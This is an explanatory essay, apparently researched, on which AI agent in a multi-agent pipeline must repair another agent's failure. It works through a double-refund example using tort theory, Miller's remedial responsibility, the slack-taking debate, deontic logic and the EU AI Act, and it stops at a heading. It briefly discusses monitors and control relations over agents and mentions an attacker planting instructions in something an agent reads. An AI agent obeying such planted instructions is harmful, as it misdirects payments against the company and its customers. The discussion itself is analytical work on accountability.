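# When one AI agent fails its duty, which other agent must repair the failure

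## What does it mean for one agent to inherit another's duty to repair?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a payment service or an email account, reads the result, and continues until it judges the task finished. Developers increasingly build systems of several agents that pass work to one another. When one agent breaks a rule or causes harm, someone usually needs to stop the failure, undo it, compensate for it or report it. The duty to do so is a remedial duty, and the agent that failed often cannot carry it out. If the duty then falls on another agent, that agent is the inheriting agent. Moral philosophers and lawyers have long argued over who must repair a wrong when the wrongdoer is dead, absent or blameless, but the question is new for teams of AI agents.

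### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent by five attributes: its underlying model, the role its instructions give it, its tools, the other agents it can contact, and the tasks it starts with. Two different agents can run on the same model. Each has its own context, which is the running text of instructions, messages and tool results that the model can read. An agent learns what another has done only through a message or a file in a shared folder.

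A pipeline is a group of agents that pass work to one another to produce one result. Usually an orchestrator divides the task and assigns the parts to subagents. In the basic team that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, a project-manager agent splits a programming job into eight pieces and gives one to each of eight coders. The manager has the best overview of the job but, unlike the coders, has no tools for writing and editing files. A handoff is the transfer of work, with its context and duties, from one agent to another. A subagent may hand part of its piece to another agent, forming a delegation chain in which A assigns work to B and B assigns work to C.

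Many pipelines also include a monitor, which is an agent or ordinary program that checks the others' work or conduct. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes monitoring that follows the work step by step from monitoring that looks only at the outcome. Outcome checks take fewer resources, but they happen after the work is done, so an error may already have caused damage by the time they find it.

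### Forty double refunds

Suppose a company owes refunds to 200 customers. An orchestrator assigns 40 customers to each of five subagents, which can send payments and emails. One subagent pays each of its 40 customers twice, emails them a confirmation, and ends its session. An hour later, a monitor that samples payments finds one customer with two refunds. The other 39 duplicates are still undiscovered.

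The payments are reversible, within limits. The company can reclaim the second refund. This is a compensating action, which offsets the earlier payment without erasing it, so the customer's statement will show both. If the customer has already spent the money, the company may only be able to ask for it back. Tomašev and colleagues list financial trades as irreversible acts, along with deleting a database and sending an external email, so it isn't safe to assume that payments can generally be reversed. Modest refunds to known customers, caught within the hour, are easier to reverse than most.

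The emails cannot be unsent. A second email can correct the first, but by then some of the 40 recipients may have read that the money is theirs and acted on it.

### What the repair consists of

The subagent's primary duty was to pay each customer once. The remedial duty exists only because it failed to do so. Logicians call an obligation that arises from a breach a contrary-to-duty obligation. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as careless injury, has the same two layers on one influential reading, the theory of corrective justice. *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes them as first-order duties, which forbid certain conduct or injuries, and second-order duties of repair, which arise when someone breaches a first-order duty.

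A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* presents the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that the reasons behind a duty normally outlive a failure to perform it. Someone who promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon, and is running late, can no longer keep the promise. They still have to turn up at 12:15, because the reasons for being there at noon now support the next best thing. In the refund case, the reason for paying once was that the company owed each customer a fixed sum and no more. That reason still holds an hour later, and it supports getting the second payment back. It is also not specific to the subagent. However, Gardner's argument concerns the person who held the original duty, and binding anyone else requires a further argument.

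Meanwhile, the primary duty stays in force. Under the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state that has breached an obligation must still perform it. A United Nations commentary on an earlier draft adds that complying with the secondary duty does not automatically release a state from the original one. Similarly, an agent that finds two payments to a customer and reverses both removes the overpayment but also leaves the customer with nothing, which is a new breach of the duty to pay once.

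The Articles also divide the remedy into parts. A state must stop the wrongful act if it is continuing, and it must make reparation, which is divided into restitution (putting things back as they were), compensation (paying for what can't be put back) and satisfaction (typically an acknowledgement or apology). A similar division is useful for agents because one agent may be able to do only some of the parts. The refund case involves four tasks.

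| Task | For the double refunds | What an agent needs for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | Pause any refunds still going out until someone has found the fault | Authority over the whole batch |
| Undo or compensate it | Find the other 39 duplicates and reclaim one payment from each of the 40 customers | The payment records, and permission to take money back |
| Tell those affected | Correct the confirmation emails and inform the company | Access to email, and authority to speak for the company |
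| Record it | Log who paid what, on whose assignment, and which payments have come back | The handoff records, and a log that outlasts the session |

Some of these may require nothing. A payment is complete once it goes through, even though its effects last, and the Articles likewise distinguish completed breaches from continuing ones. If all five subagents have finished, there is nothing left to stop, but if another subagent is still working from the same faulty instruction, stopping it comes first.

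When several agents share a repair, the other tasks depend on recording what each agent has done. If two agents each reclaim "the duplicate" from the same customer, together they will take back the whole refund, unless one can see what the other has done. Tomašev and colleagues ask for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, mainly so that people can later trace accountability, but the agents doing the repair need that record before any auditor does.

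Civil recourse theory, a rival account of tort law, denies that a duty of repair arises at the moment of breach. It holds that the breach gives the victim a power to seek redress, which the victim may choose not to use, and that the wrongdoer owes damages only once a claim succeeds or the parties settle. This may well describe courts better, but it fits an automated pipeline badly because a company cannot demand the return of money it does not know it has lost. So some agent must at least be responsible for telling those affected before anyone makes a demand.

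### Cause, blame and remedy

People who ask who is "responsible" for the double refunds may want to know who caused them, who is to blame, or who must now act. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Researchers who trace failures in multi-agent systems usually define the cause by a counterfactual. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) looks for the earliest decisive step, meaning the first step where replacing the agent's action with an ideal one would have turned the failure into a success. A language model reads the log and estimates which step that was. Human annotators find the same work laborious and often disagree. For the refunds, the earliest decisive step is presumably the subagent's first duplicate payment, or the orchestrator's instruction if it was ambiguous.

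*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for the same problem, attributes a failure to a later verifier if that verifier had the explicit job of catching the error and missed it, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under this rule, a monitor assigned to approve every refund before it went out would be the cause of the double payments, but one that only samples payments an hour later would not. So the question of cause depends partly on who had the duty to check, even though it looks purely factual.

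An agent may have to repair harm it is not to blame for. In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, the political philosopher David Miller (2008) holds that an agent is blamable only if it knew, or should have known, that what it did was harmful. He imagines a polluter who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it dangerous. If the waste turns out to cause lasting damage, the polluter is not to blame but must still clean up or pay compensation. Miller allows exceptions, for instance where the causal link is very indirect. Tort law can be similarly strict. In a leading case recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a farmer tried to make a hayrick less likely to catch fire, but made the danger worse and burned down a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities and still found him liable. On either view, nobody has to decide whether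 a language model can be blamed before deciding that the 40 payments need reversing.

The duty to act can also fall on someone who did not cause the harm. In Miller's example, his grandfather stole a painting from yours, and it now hangs in Miller's hall. If Miller knows how it got there, he has to give it back. As Brooks explains Miller's wider theory in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, a nation can owe help to people in need because their situation "demands to be put right", even if the nation did not cause it and is not to blame for it.

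A third party can fulfill someone's duty to repair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and insurers do so routinely, but nobody can take on another person's punishment by serving their prison sentence. Without this difference, it would make little sense to speak of an agent inheriting a duty to repair. The difference also means that an agent that takes over the refunds does not admit fault by doing so, and that repair can start while the cause is still disputed. Repair should not wait for that dispute to end, because the customers may be spending the money.

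### Why the repair often cannot stay with the agent that failed

The duty to repair a failure seems to fall first on the agent that caused it. Miller finds the "polluter pays" principle sound in itself, and Tomašev and colleagues hold that agents remain accountable for everything in the tasks they accept, including the parts they pass on. In a pipeline, though, the agent that failed may be the wrong one to make the repair, or it may be unavailable.

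To begin with, the agent's session may have ended. In the software that Srinivasan and colleagues built for their experiments, an idle agent wakes when a new message arrives, but the whole run ends once every agent's queue is empty, and messages sent after that reach no one. The company can start a fresh agent with the same model, role and tools, but the new agent will have no trace of the 40 payments in its context unless someone supplies the log. Miller faces a similar problem with old greenhouse-gas emissions, because the people responsible "have mostly left the scene". He looks for a unit that lasts long enough to carry their responsibility, and argues that nations are of the right kind. In a pipeline, that unit could be the model, the role or the company, among others, and the choice affects who must make the repair. The model is a poor choice because every agent in a given team in Srinivasan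 and colleagues' experiments ran on the same one, so "the model that did it" also includes agents that did nothing wrong.

Good security practice also hinders repair by restricting agents' permissions. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that access for high-stakes work last only as long as the task, and that a delegating agent pass on only the permissions the subtask requires. A subagent assigned to send refunds could not then pull money back, even during its session. They also recommend that suspicious behaviour should immediately cancel active credentials across the delegation chain. This limits further damage but could also lock out the agents best placed to undo the damage already done.

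The subagent may not have detected its failure, either. Its context shows a successful task in which it made the payments and sent the confirmations. Tomašev and colleagues note that errors may surface long after a task is marked complete. They propose lowering the agent's reputation score retroactively, which gives it a reason to repair the error even when it no longer owes any money. But this works only if the agent persists and seeks future work, and a subagent whose session lasted a few minutes has no future work to lose.

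Finally, the agent that failed may be unfit to make the repair. If it paid everyone twice because it misread the payment system's replies, it may well issue every reversal twice for the same reason. If an outside attacker planted instructions in something it read, restoring its access to the payment system gives the attacker a second chance. An hour after the failure, with one duplicate on record, nobody can yet tell which of these happened.

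That leaves the other parties to the refunds. The orchestrator chose who would pay whom, but may treat the job as done. Four subagents handled the same kind of payment correctly for other customers. The monitor has the only evidence, but may be unable to move money. The last party is the company, whose staff have not yet heard about the failure. Assigning the duty to the pipeline as a whole risks the problem Miller describes for climate change: if the obligation falls on human beings collectively, no particular person has a defined obligation, and each can pass it to someone else.

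## Does a duty pass to someone else when its first holder fails?

Miller's answer to that problem is to look for connections between the people who need help and those who could give it. Brooks (2011), in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, quotes him as saying that wherever people suffer and someone could relieve it, others are "morally bound to hold somebody" responsible for doing so. The connections determine who is initially responsible, but not whether anyone else must do more when that agent does less. Philosophers call that separate dispute the debate over taking up the slack.

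### Six connections and no formula

Suppose a hired boat capsizes on a lake, leaving six children in the water. Miller recognises six connections that could give someone a special duty to help them. Collins (2016), in *Distributing states duties*, defines these connections roughly as follows.

| Connection | What ties an agent to the children | Who that could be at the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The agent contributed to the situation, in a merely causal way | A passing skipper whose wake rocked the boat |
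| Outcome responsibility | The situation counts as the agent's doing, with or without blame | The guide who took the children out after every sensible check |
| Moral responsibility | The agent is to blame | The boat's owner, who knew about a crack in the hull |
| Capacity | The agent is especially able to help | The strongest swimmer on the shore |
| Benefit | The agent gains from the situation | A rival hire firm that will pick up the owner's customers |
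| Community | The agent has an associative relationship with the children | Their teacher |

Miller gives none of these priority. According to Brooks, he accepts that "there is no algorithm" for settling conflicts between them and relies on intuition to decide which matters most. Dzah, in a thesis on the theory, reads Miller as weighing all six equally. Equal weights would probably send the boat's owner into the water, because he is to blame, the accident is his doing and he helped to cause it. That would be a bad result if he can't swim. Intuition gives a better answer, since almost anyone would send the strongest swimmer and bill the owner afterwards. But intuition is less useful for orchestrators and subagents, because few people have settled intuitions about them.

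Brooks objects to how the theory weighs the connections and proposes a two-tiered procedure instead. In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks also objects that a state that caused suffering abroad, and is to blame for it, may end up with no duty to remedy it. In the lake example, this seems acceptable as long as somebody holds the owner to account afterwards. Brooks adds that no international mechanism makes the chosen state help or holds the guilty one to account. This objection is harder to answer, because a theory can identify the right rescuer without ensuring that the rescue happens.

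Brooks also thinks Miller considers too few candidates. Miller gives remedial duties to nations, partly because their members share an identity that is valuable in itself and brings duties with it. Brooks replies that an organised religion, and perhaps a profession, can meet the same tests. This seems right, but having more candidates also makes the weighing harder.

### Two rescuers who stay on the shore

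*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley, 2023) describes a case in which six children are drowning and three people, Lee, Smith and Jones, can reach them. Each person can save two children easily and three at most, so a fair division is two each. Lee saves two children and then sees that Smith and Jones don't intend to save anyone. She has time to save one more, but at least three children will drown whatever she does.

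The philosopher Liam Murphy holds that Lee may stop at two, because it would be unfair to ask her to bear more than she would have borne if everyone had done their part. Collins quotes his reasoning in *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*: "your responsibility remains your responsibility, it does not become mine." Miller (2013), in *Justice for Earthlings*, explains that a stricter version of this view limits the burden on Lee, not the number of rescues. If three children were clinging to one oar, and she could tow them all in for the effort of two ordinary rescues, she would have to do it. But if the third rescue adds anything to her burden, she may stop at two. Miller acknowledges that many people think she obviously must rescue the third child.

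Miller agrees with Murphy about what justice requires, but he does not think Lee may simply go home. He argues that once the rescuers have a fair division of the work and Lee has done her part, Smith and Jones alone are responsible for the remaining injustice. He compares this to a case where Bert steals Anne's money and Charles can return it. Charles would very likely be right to return it, but he commits no injustice if he doesn't.

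Miller rejects the possible reply that Lee was responsible for all six children from the start and that the fair division only reduced what she expected to have to do. In Miller's view, this reply doesn't treat Smith and Jones as responsible adults. It would make Lee like a mother who asks her small children to help clear the table, knowing that the whole job is hers in the end.

To test whether the third rescue is a duty of justice, Miller asks whether an outsider could enforce it. Suppose a passer-by who can't swim is allowed to threaten to push Smith's car into the lake unless Smith helps. If Smith and Jones ignore her, Miller's intuition is that she still isn't allowed to threaten Lee, who has already saved two children. He still thinks Lee has an obligation, which he calls humanitarian. If Lee refuses, she deserves blame, and the child she leaves behind has a complaint against her. But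 the main complaint is against Smith and Jones, and if anyone owes restitution, they do.

Miller and his critics agree that Lee should save the third child, but they disagree about whether anyone may make her do it. Miller's argument on that point rests largely on an intuition about the passer-by.

Miller also makes two qualifications that matter more for pipelines than his main claim does. First, his argument covers only people who could help and choose not to. If Smith is paralysed by fear, responsibility returns to the whole group and the others must divide it again. If Jones is willing, Jones and Lee would then each owe three rescues as a matter of justice. Second, his argument concerns people who merely happen to be on the scene. When a team has taken on a task and a member backs out or can't continue, Miller says, people often think the rest must finish it.

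An agent whose session has ended is unable to act, not unwilling, and a pipeline is more like a team than a crowd on a lakeshore. So even on Miller's restrictive view, the duty to finish a repair would usually pass to the other agents. A subagent that is still running but hasn't noticed its error is harder to classify, though it isn't shirking in Miller's sense.

### What Lee owes the child, and what Smith owes Lee

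Anja Karnein, as Collins reports, distinguishes two relationships that the fairness objection treats as one. Smith and Jones owe it to Lee to do their share, and Lee owes it to the children to save them if she can do so at a reasonable cost. Smith can therefore treat Lee unfairly without releasing her from her duty to the third child. Karnein can agree with Murphy that the extra rescue is unfair, and with Miller that Smith and Jones remain responsible for their shares, and still conclude that Lee must rescue the third child. This seems to me the most useful argument in the debate because it explains how both sides' intuitions can be correct.

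Philosophers disagree about how much the unfairness matters. Finley agrees with Karnein that it doesn't weaken Lee's duty at all and affects only what Smith and Jones owe her afterwards. Collins weighs the unfairness against the harm to the victims and the burden of the remedy. According to Finley, Keith Horton thinks Lee's complaint grows stronger the more of the others' work she has to do. On all three views, Lee must go back in when one extra rescue would save a child's life. The views could lead to different conclusions when the extra work is large and the harm is small, as might be the case with 40 modest refunds.

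Zofia Stemplowska defends the duty to take up the slack where the victims are in dire need. One objection is that this duty lets shirkers make morality more demanding for everyone else. Collins, drawing on Stemplowska, answers that other people's conduct creates many ordinary duties, including the duty to help someone whom a third party has put in danger. If Smith had pushed the children into the lake, nobody would think that Lee owed them any less. But the defence doesn't extend to a company that has paid 40 refunds twice, because the company is not in dire need.

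Murphy and Miller attribute the unfairness to the principle that would require Lee to do more, while Finley blames Smith and Jones for shifting their burden onto Lee. On Finley's account, Smith and Jones wrong both Lee and the children they should have saved.

Jones has the clever defence that refusing to help added nothing to Lee's work. Smith was never going to help, so if Jones had joined in, Jones and Lee would have saved three of the six children each. Lee would have saved three either way, but three children died who would have lived if Jones had helped.

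Finley answers with a case in which two people each hold one ingredient of an antidote that a poisoned patient needs, and neither ingredient works alone. If one offers hers and the other refuses, only the one who refuses is responsible for the death. If both refuse, both are responsible, even though neither could have saved the patient alone. Neither showed more willingness to help than the other, so the patient has a complaint against both. By the same reasoning, if several agents ignored the same failure, none could excuse itself by citing the others' inaction.

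Suppose each rescue ruins £100 worth of Lee's clothes. Finley measures Lee's fair share by what she would have done if everyone had complied, which is two rescues. Lee made one more than that, so she is £100 worse off than she should be and could recover that amount. Smith and Jones might pay her £50 each, although Finley gives no formula for dividing the cost.

Italy made a similar claim on a much larger scale when it asked the rest of the European Union to help pay for a naval rescue programme. It had started the programme after more than 300 people died in a shipwreck off Lampedusa in 2013, and Finley credits it with saving some 200,000 people in a year. The Union replaced it with a programme that critics faulted for putting border control ahead of rescue. A fair claim to share costs doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay, or that the rescues will continue.

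The philosopher L. J. Cohen also feared that if everyone knows that others must do the work shirkers leave undone, even people inclined to help will leave it to them. Finley replies that shirkers remain in the wrong, so other people's duty to step in gives them no moral excuse. But Finley does not answer the psychological worry that people will in fact help less, which is the one that would matter to someone designing a team.

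### Groups in which nobody has a share

So far the argument has assumed that the three rescuers had a joint duty to save six children, which they could divide into shares of two. Collins thinks it is a category error to assign a duty to a group that is not itself an agent, because only agents can act and so only agents can have duties to act. On her account, a group agent such as an airline has its own procedure for making decisions, distinct from those of its members. Groups such as "polluters" and "the affluent" have no such procedure.

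If Collins is right, three strangers on a lakeshore have no joint duty and therefore no shares, so Lee isn't taking up anyone's slack. She has to save as many children as she can without excessive sacrifice, which in this case means three. If the three were a lifeguard crew, their roles would give each of them a share, and her third rescue would take up someone else's slack. A pipeline has roles too, but whether it makes decisions as a unit depends on how its developers built it.

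Collins is mainly concerned with harms that no member of a group ever had a duty to remedy. In 1979 an Air New Zealand jet crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. The official inquiry attributed the mistake behind the crash less to the people who made it than to the airline's incompetent administrative procedures. Collins calls the result a collective duty gap, in which a group has caused harm that someone should remedy, but no member did anything serious enough to owe the remedy. A duty gap concerns who has to act now, whereas a responsibility gap concerns blame, control or causation in the past.

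Two of Miller's connections, capacity and benefit, would fill this gap, but Collins thinks they would often select the wrong agent. Suppose the rival airline Qantas had far more money than Air New Zealand and gained passengers because of the crash. It would still be odd to say that Qantas had to support the victims' families.

Collins bases the duty on commitments instead. If two people have committed to each other to pursue a permissible goal, and one causes harm while pursuing it reasonably, the other must help with the remedy. In her example, Bert and Charles have committed to each other to put on free concerts in the town square. Bert is wheeling his piano away with reasonable care when he drops it on Anne's foot, and he can't pay her hospital bill. Charles has a duty to help pay, even though he did nothing wrong. Similarly, if Lee, Smith and Jones had organised the children's boat trip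 together, and the boat had capsized despite Smith's careful steering, all three would owe the families a remedy.

The requirement that Bert act reasonably is a serious limit. If he had been reckless and had no money, Charles would owe nothing on this basis, even though Anne would need the money just as much. Collins accepts that commitments leave some gaps. For instance, an airline's cabin cleaner may never have committed to the goals that led to a crash.

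Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, disagrees with Collins about when a group of strangers has a duty. Suppose beachgoers can save a swimmer only by forming a human chain. Collins holds that each of them must first help organise the group, and that only an organised group can have the duty to save the swimmer. Aas holds that the group has this duty as soon as each person ought to be willing to join, provided their willingness is reasonably likely to produce the chain.

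Aas also considers what members owe when the others won't act, and concludes that they must be prepared to do their part if they become sufficiently certain that the others will do theirs. If they can act together only by signalling that they are ready, they must also be willing to signal. A rule that everyone must do their part regardless would require a tow-truck driver to hitch up a car even when the company has nowhere to take it. A rule that everyone must do their part only if the others do would excuse a lazy crew, since nobody would start.

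Suppose the last three children at the lake are too far out to reach without a human chain. Lee does nothing wrong by staying on the shore, as long as she is ready to go if Smith and Jones are. Smith and Jones are not ready, so neither can use the other's refusal as an excuse.

### Which premises hold for software agents

Nobody in this debate thinks Lee excuses Smith and Jones by saving the third child. A second agent can therefore acquire a duty to act while the first remains answerable for its failure, and the second may have a claim to recover its costs. There is no rule in the debate for choosing among several agents that could make the repair.

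Some of the premises in this debate may also fail for software. Murphy's objection assumes that others can treat Lee unfairly by leaving her extra work. Miller's assumes that she and the shirkers are responsible moral agents, and that she could justifiably resent them. Whether any of this is true of a language-model agent is an open question, but the duty to repair may not depend on the answer. The fairness objection disappears if an agent can't be treated unfairly, and even if it can, Karnein's argument still applies, because the customers' claim to a repair is separate from any complaint that one agent has against another.

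The burdens differ too. Lee gets cold and ruins her clothes, whereas when a subagent takes over a repair, the company pays for the extra computing and other customers may wait longer for the work the subagent was already doing. These burdens fall on people, so they can limit how much an agent should take on even if burdens on the agent itself count for nothing. If different companies run the two agents, one may have a claim against the other, but a company that runs both pays either way.

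## Can the passing of a remedial duty be written as a formal rule?

At the lake, Lee can see Smith and Jones standing on the shore and work out what she owes the third child. An agent in a pipeline mostly follows prewritten instructions, so if it is to take over another agent's repair, a developer has to specify in advance when that duty arises and who then holds it.

A remedial duty is hard to formalize precisely even with a single agent. It is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which means it arises from a violation, but in the most familiar logic of obligation, what an agent ought to do depends only on worlds in which nobody violates anything.

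### One customer, two payments and a contradiction

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a four-sentence puzzle. The same pattern fits one customer in the refund case. Here O(X) means that X ought to be so, ¬ means "not", and → means "if, then".

| Sentence | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The subagent ought to pay the customer once. | O(once) |
| If it doesn't, someone ought to reclaim a payment. | ¬once → O(reclaim) |
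| It ought to be that, if the subagent pays once, nobody reclaims a payment. | O(once → ¬reclaim) |
| The subagent did not pay once. | ¬once |

All four hold in the refund case, and none of them seems to conflict with another or repeat it.

In standard deontic logic, O(X) is true when X holds in every ideal world, meaning every course of events in which everyone does what they ought. The logic also assumes that at least one such world exists. The problem then arises in three steps.

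1. In every ideal world the subagent pays once, and in every ideal world where it pays once, nobody reclaims anything. So nobody reclaims anything in any ideal world, which gives O(¬reclaim).
2. The subagent did not in fact pay once, and if it didn't, someone ought to reclaim a payment. This gives O(reclaim).
3. An ideal world would therefore have to contain both a reclaimed payment and no reclaimed payment, which is impossible.

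Anything follows from a contradiction, so an automated reasoner using these rules could also conclude that the customer should get a third payment.

Moving the O doesn't help much. If the second sentence becomes O(¬once → reclaim), the contradiction goes away, but O(¬reclaim) still holds, so the duplicate payment ought not to be reclaimed. The reworded sentence also adds nothing, because the subagent pays once in every ideal world, which makes O(¬once → q) true for any q. If the third sentence becomes once → O(¬reclaim) instead, the duty to reclaim remains, but every ideal world then contains both a single payment and its recovery, which leaves the customer with no refund.

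A dyadic, or conditional, operator avoids this by attaching a condition to each obligation. O(reclaim | ¬once) means that someone ought to reclaim a payment given that the subagent did not pay exactly once. One simple way to interpret the operator is to rank the possible outcomes and look only at the best of those that meet the condition. Suppose a single payment left alone ranks first, a double payment with one payment reclaimed ranks second, and everything else ranks lower. The subagent then ought to pay once, because the best outcome overall has a single payment, but if it pays twice, someone ought to reclaim a payment, because that leads to the best outcome still possible. These two obligations don't clash, because they concern different sets of outcomes.

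A further step is needed to get from a conditional duty to a duty to act today. José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who developed a well-known dyadic deontic logic, handle this step by separating ideal from actual obligations. Ideal obligations depend on what was potentially open to the agents, and actual ones on what is still open. Once both payments have gone through, a single payment is no longer possible, so the actual duty is to reclaim one. The duty to pay once remains as an ideal obligation, so the logic still represents the violation. The same distinction applies to Gardner's late lunch guest at 12:15.

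### When the law gives the duty to another body

The European Union's AI Act contains many contrary-to-duty obligations. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) fits Article 20 to Chisholm's pattern. Providers of high-risk AI systems ought to comply with the Act, and a provider with reason to think that its system doesn't comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Lawniczak and Benzmüller first word the pattern's third sentence to say that the provider of a compliant system "must not" take corrective action, but concede in a footnote that "need not" might be better. For refunds, the rule has to say "must not", because taking back a correct refund does harm.

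Lawniczak tested this using Carmo and Jones's logic in Isabelle/HOL, a program for constructing and checking proofs. The program found a consistent model of the sentences and derived the provider's duty to inform the authorities. It also found a counterexample to a deliberately absurd conclusion, that the provider ought to kill everyone. In a second test, on importers' duty to keep a non-conforming system off the market, the program confirmed that the opposite duty does not follow, although it would in standard deontic logic.

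The importer's case already involves two agents, because the provider ought to make the system conform. But the encoding includes only the system, which ought to conform and, if it doesn't, ought to be off the market. It leaves out who must keep the system off the market, which a rule for a pipeline needs to specify.

Article 36(4) is a clearer example. Notified bodies are organisations that assess whether high-risk AI systems meet the Act's requirements, and a national notifying authority designates them. If the authority concludes that a notified body no longer meets the requirements for notified bodies or is failing in its obligations, the authority must "restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation". The statute assigns the duty to respond to the authority before any violation occurs, so nobody has to weigh Miller's six connections afterwards.

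The article also has two triggers. The authority must investigate without delay when it has sufficient reason to suspect a problem, but it does not have to act on the designation until it reaches a conclusion. A monitor that has found one duplicate refund out of a possible 40 is at the first stage.

Lawniczak points out a difficulty with the words "no longer". Strictly, a notified body has to meet the requirements only before the authority designates it. A body that later stops meeting them may have violated nothing, and the authority's duty to investigate is then an ordinary conditional duty. Lawniczak also offers a reading on which the body must keep meeting the requirements, which restores Chisholm's pattern. Developers could take advantage of this ambiguity by writing repair duties as ordinary conditional duties. Under a rule that begins "if a customer holds two refunds", an agent can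 start the repair without anyone having to establish that an agent broke a rule.

Lawniczak tried three ways of putting agents into the logic, but none of these encodings covers Article 36(4) itself. A temporal logic of "seeing to it that" can express that a particular agent ought to bring something about. The tools proved most of its axioms and refuted none, but they could not find a model to confirm that it was consistent. In this logic, every moment has a later one and time never loops back. Lawniczak suspects that the logic has only infinite models, which the model finder cannot build.

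Giving providers and importers separate obligation operators worked better than using a single operator that takes the agent as a parameter. With separate operators, the program found models with up to two possible worlds, and the encoding represented contrary-to-duty obligations without problems. The single operator is more flexible because it can pick out a subset of agents by their characteristics, but it had problems with contrary-to-duty obligations. The program found no model of this version with more than one world, and a single world cannot represent a difference between what happened and what ought to have happened.

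Separate operators may be enough for a pipeline with a few fixed roles, but they are awkward for the refunds, where the primary duty belongs to one of five subagents in the same role.

### Power, coordination and control

With operators like these, a developer still has to write out every inherited duty by hand. A logic of organisations from the mid-2000s instead derives them from the structure of the group. *Foundations of Organizational Structures in Multiagent Systems* (Grossi, Dignum and colleagues, 2005) describes an organisation by three relations between roles. *Organizational Structure and Responsibility* (Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum, 2006) refines these relations and adds several definitions of responsibility.

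| Relation | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| Power(r, s) | If the agent in role r delegates a task to the agent in role s, the agent in role s ought to do it. |
| Coordination(r, s) | If the agent in role r has checked a fact, it ought to tell the agent in role s, which then knows it. |
| Control(r, s) | If the agent in role r monitors the agent in role s and finds its task not achieved, the agent in role r ought to achieve it. |

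A duty passes from one agent to another through the control relation. Suppose agent a's role controls agent b's role, and φ is the state that b should have brought about. After a monitors b, the logic gives ¬φ → O(a, φ), so if φ doesn't hold, a ought to bring it about. Grossi and colleagues add that a ought to monitor b whenever a knows that b has the obligation. In the later version by Royakkers and colleagues, a's duty can arise before b fails, as soon as b's task becomes harder to achieve.

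Royakkers and colleagues then distinguish four kinds of responsibility. To apply them to the refunds, suppose that the company's plan assigns all 200 refunds to the orchestrator's role, and that the monitor's role controls the subagents' roles.

| Kind | When an agent has it | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | It does something that makes a task fail or puts it in danger | The subagent that paid twice |
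| Task-based | The plan assigns the task to its role | The orchestrator |
| Social | It has task-based responsibility, and the task has failed or is in danger | The orchestrator |
| Failure-based | Its role controls the role of the agent in question | The monitor |

None of these amounts to blame, which also requires knowledge. In their example, the chairman of an editorial board forgets to tell a member that reviews are due within a week. The member causes the board to miss its deadline but is not blameworthy.

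Task-based responsibility depends only on the plan and on who plays which role. Delegation changes neither. When the orchestrator delegates 40 refunds, the subagent acquires an obligation through Power, but the orchestrator stays responsible for the refunds because the plan still lists them under its role. Royakkers and colleagues make the same point by having a subordinate tell the delegator, "you were the one appointed to it".

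Oddly, this means that when a session ends, a new agent in the orchestrator's role takes on that role's task-based responsibility at once. But a delegated obligation belongs to the agent that received it, so a replacement subagent doesn't take it on until someone delegates it again.

### The refunds, step by step

Let A be the orchestrator, B the subagent that paid twice, and C the monitor. Let φ be the statement that each of B's 40 customers ends up with exactly one refund. The orchestrator's role has Power over the subagents' role and a Coordination link to it. The monitor's role has Control over the subagents' role and a Coordination link to the orchestrator's.

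1. The plan assigns φ to A's role as part of the whole batch, so A ought to achieve φ.
2. A delegates φ to B. By Power, B ought to achieve φ. A informs B of this, so B knows it.
3. C knows about B's obligation. By Control, C ought to monitor B.
4. C monitors B and finds that φ is false. One duplicate is enough to show this, even though C doesn't know about the other 39. By Control, C ought to achieve φ.
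5. By Coordination, C ought to inform A that φ is false. Once C has done so, A knows it.
6. A's obligation to achieve φ still stands, and because φ has failed, A now has social responsibility as well.

So the monitor must inform the orchestrator, and both of them must recover the money. B's obligation also remains. In a similar derivation by Grossi and colleagues, the last line still contains the delegated obligation. Three agents now have the same duty, and the logic does not rank them.

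It also gives a duty to the monitor, which may have no permission to move money. Grossi and colleagues assume that every agent has the capabilities its role requires and leave who empowers whom to future work. They give access to electronic money as an example of what an agent might need for a delegated task. A developer could instead give the orchestrator Control over the subagents, since Grossi and colleagues allow the delegating role to be the controlling one. The duty from Control would then arise only once the orchestrator had itself monitored the subagent. Hearing about the failure from the monitor does not count as monitoring in this logic, though the orchestrator would still have its original obligation under the plan.

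The result depends heavily on how the developer words the task. Here φ describes what each customer ends up with, so reclaiming a payment makes φ true again. If the task were "send each customer a refund", a double payment would satisfy it and no duty would arise. If the task were "send exactly one payment", nobody could satisfy it after a double payment, and Control would require the monitor to do the impossible. Control passes on only the failed task, with no separate duty to undo harm, so the developer has to describe each task as a state that a repair can restore. No one in the derivation has to correct the 40 confirmation emails either, because φ doesn't mention them and the customers have no role in the organisation.

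Grossi and colleagues call an organisation sound if, for every Power relation, the delegating role can inform the role it delegates to, and some role controls that second role. This is a useful test for a pipeline, which fails it if a subagent passes ten of its refunds to another agent that no monitor covers. But the definition doesn't require a route from the controller back to the agent that delegated the work, so a pipeline could pass even if its monitor has no one to report a failure to. The controller can also fail. Extra layers of control make recovery more likely, but Grossi and colleagues consider the problem of controlling the controllers unsolvable.

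### A contract with a reparation clause

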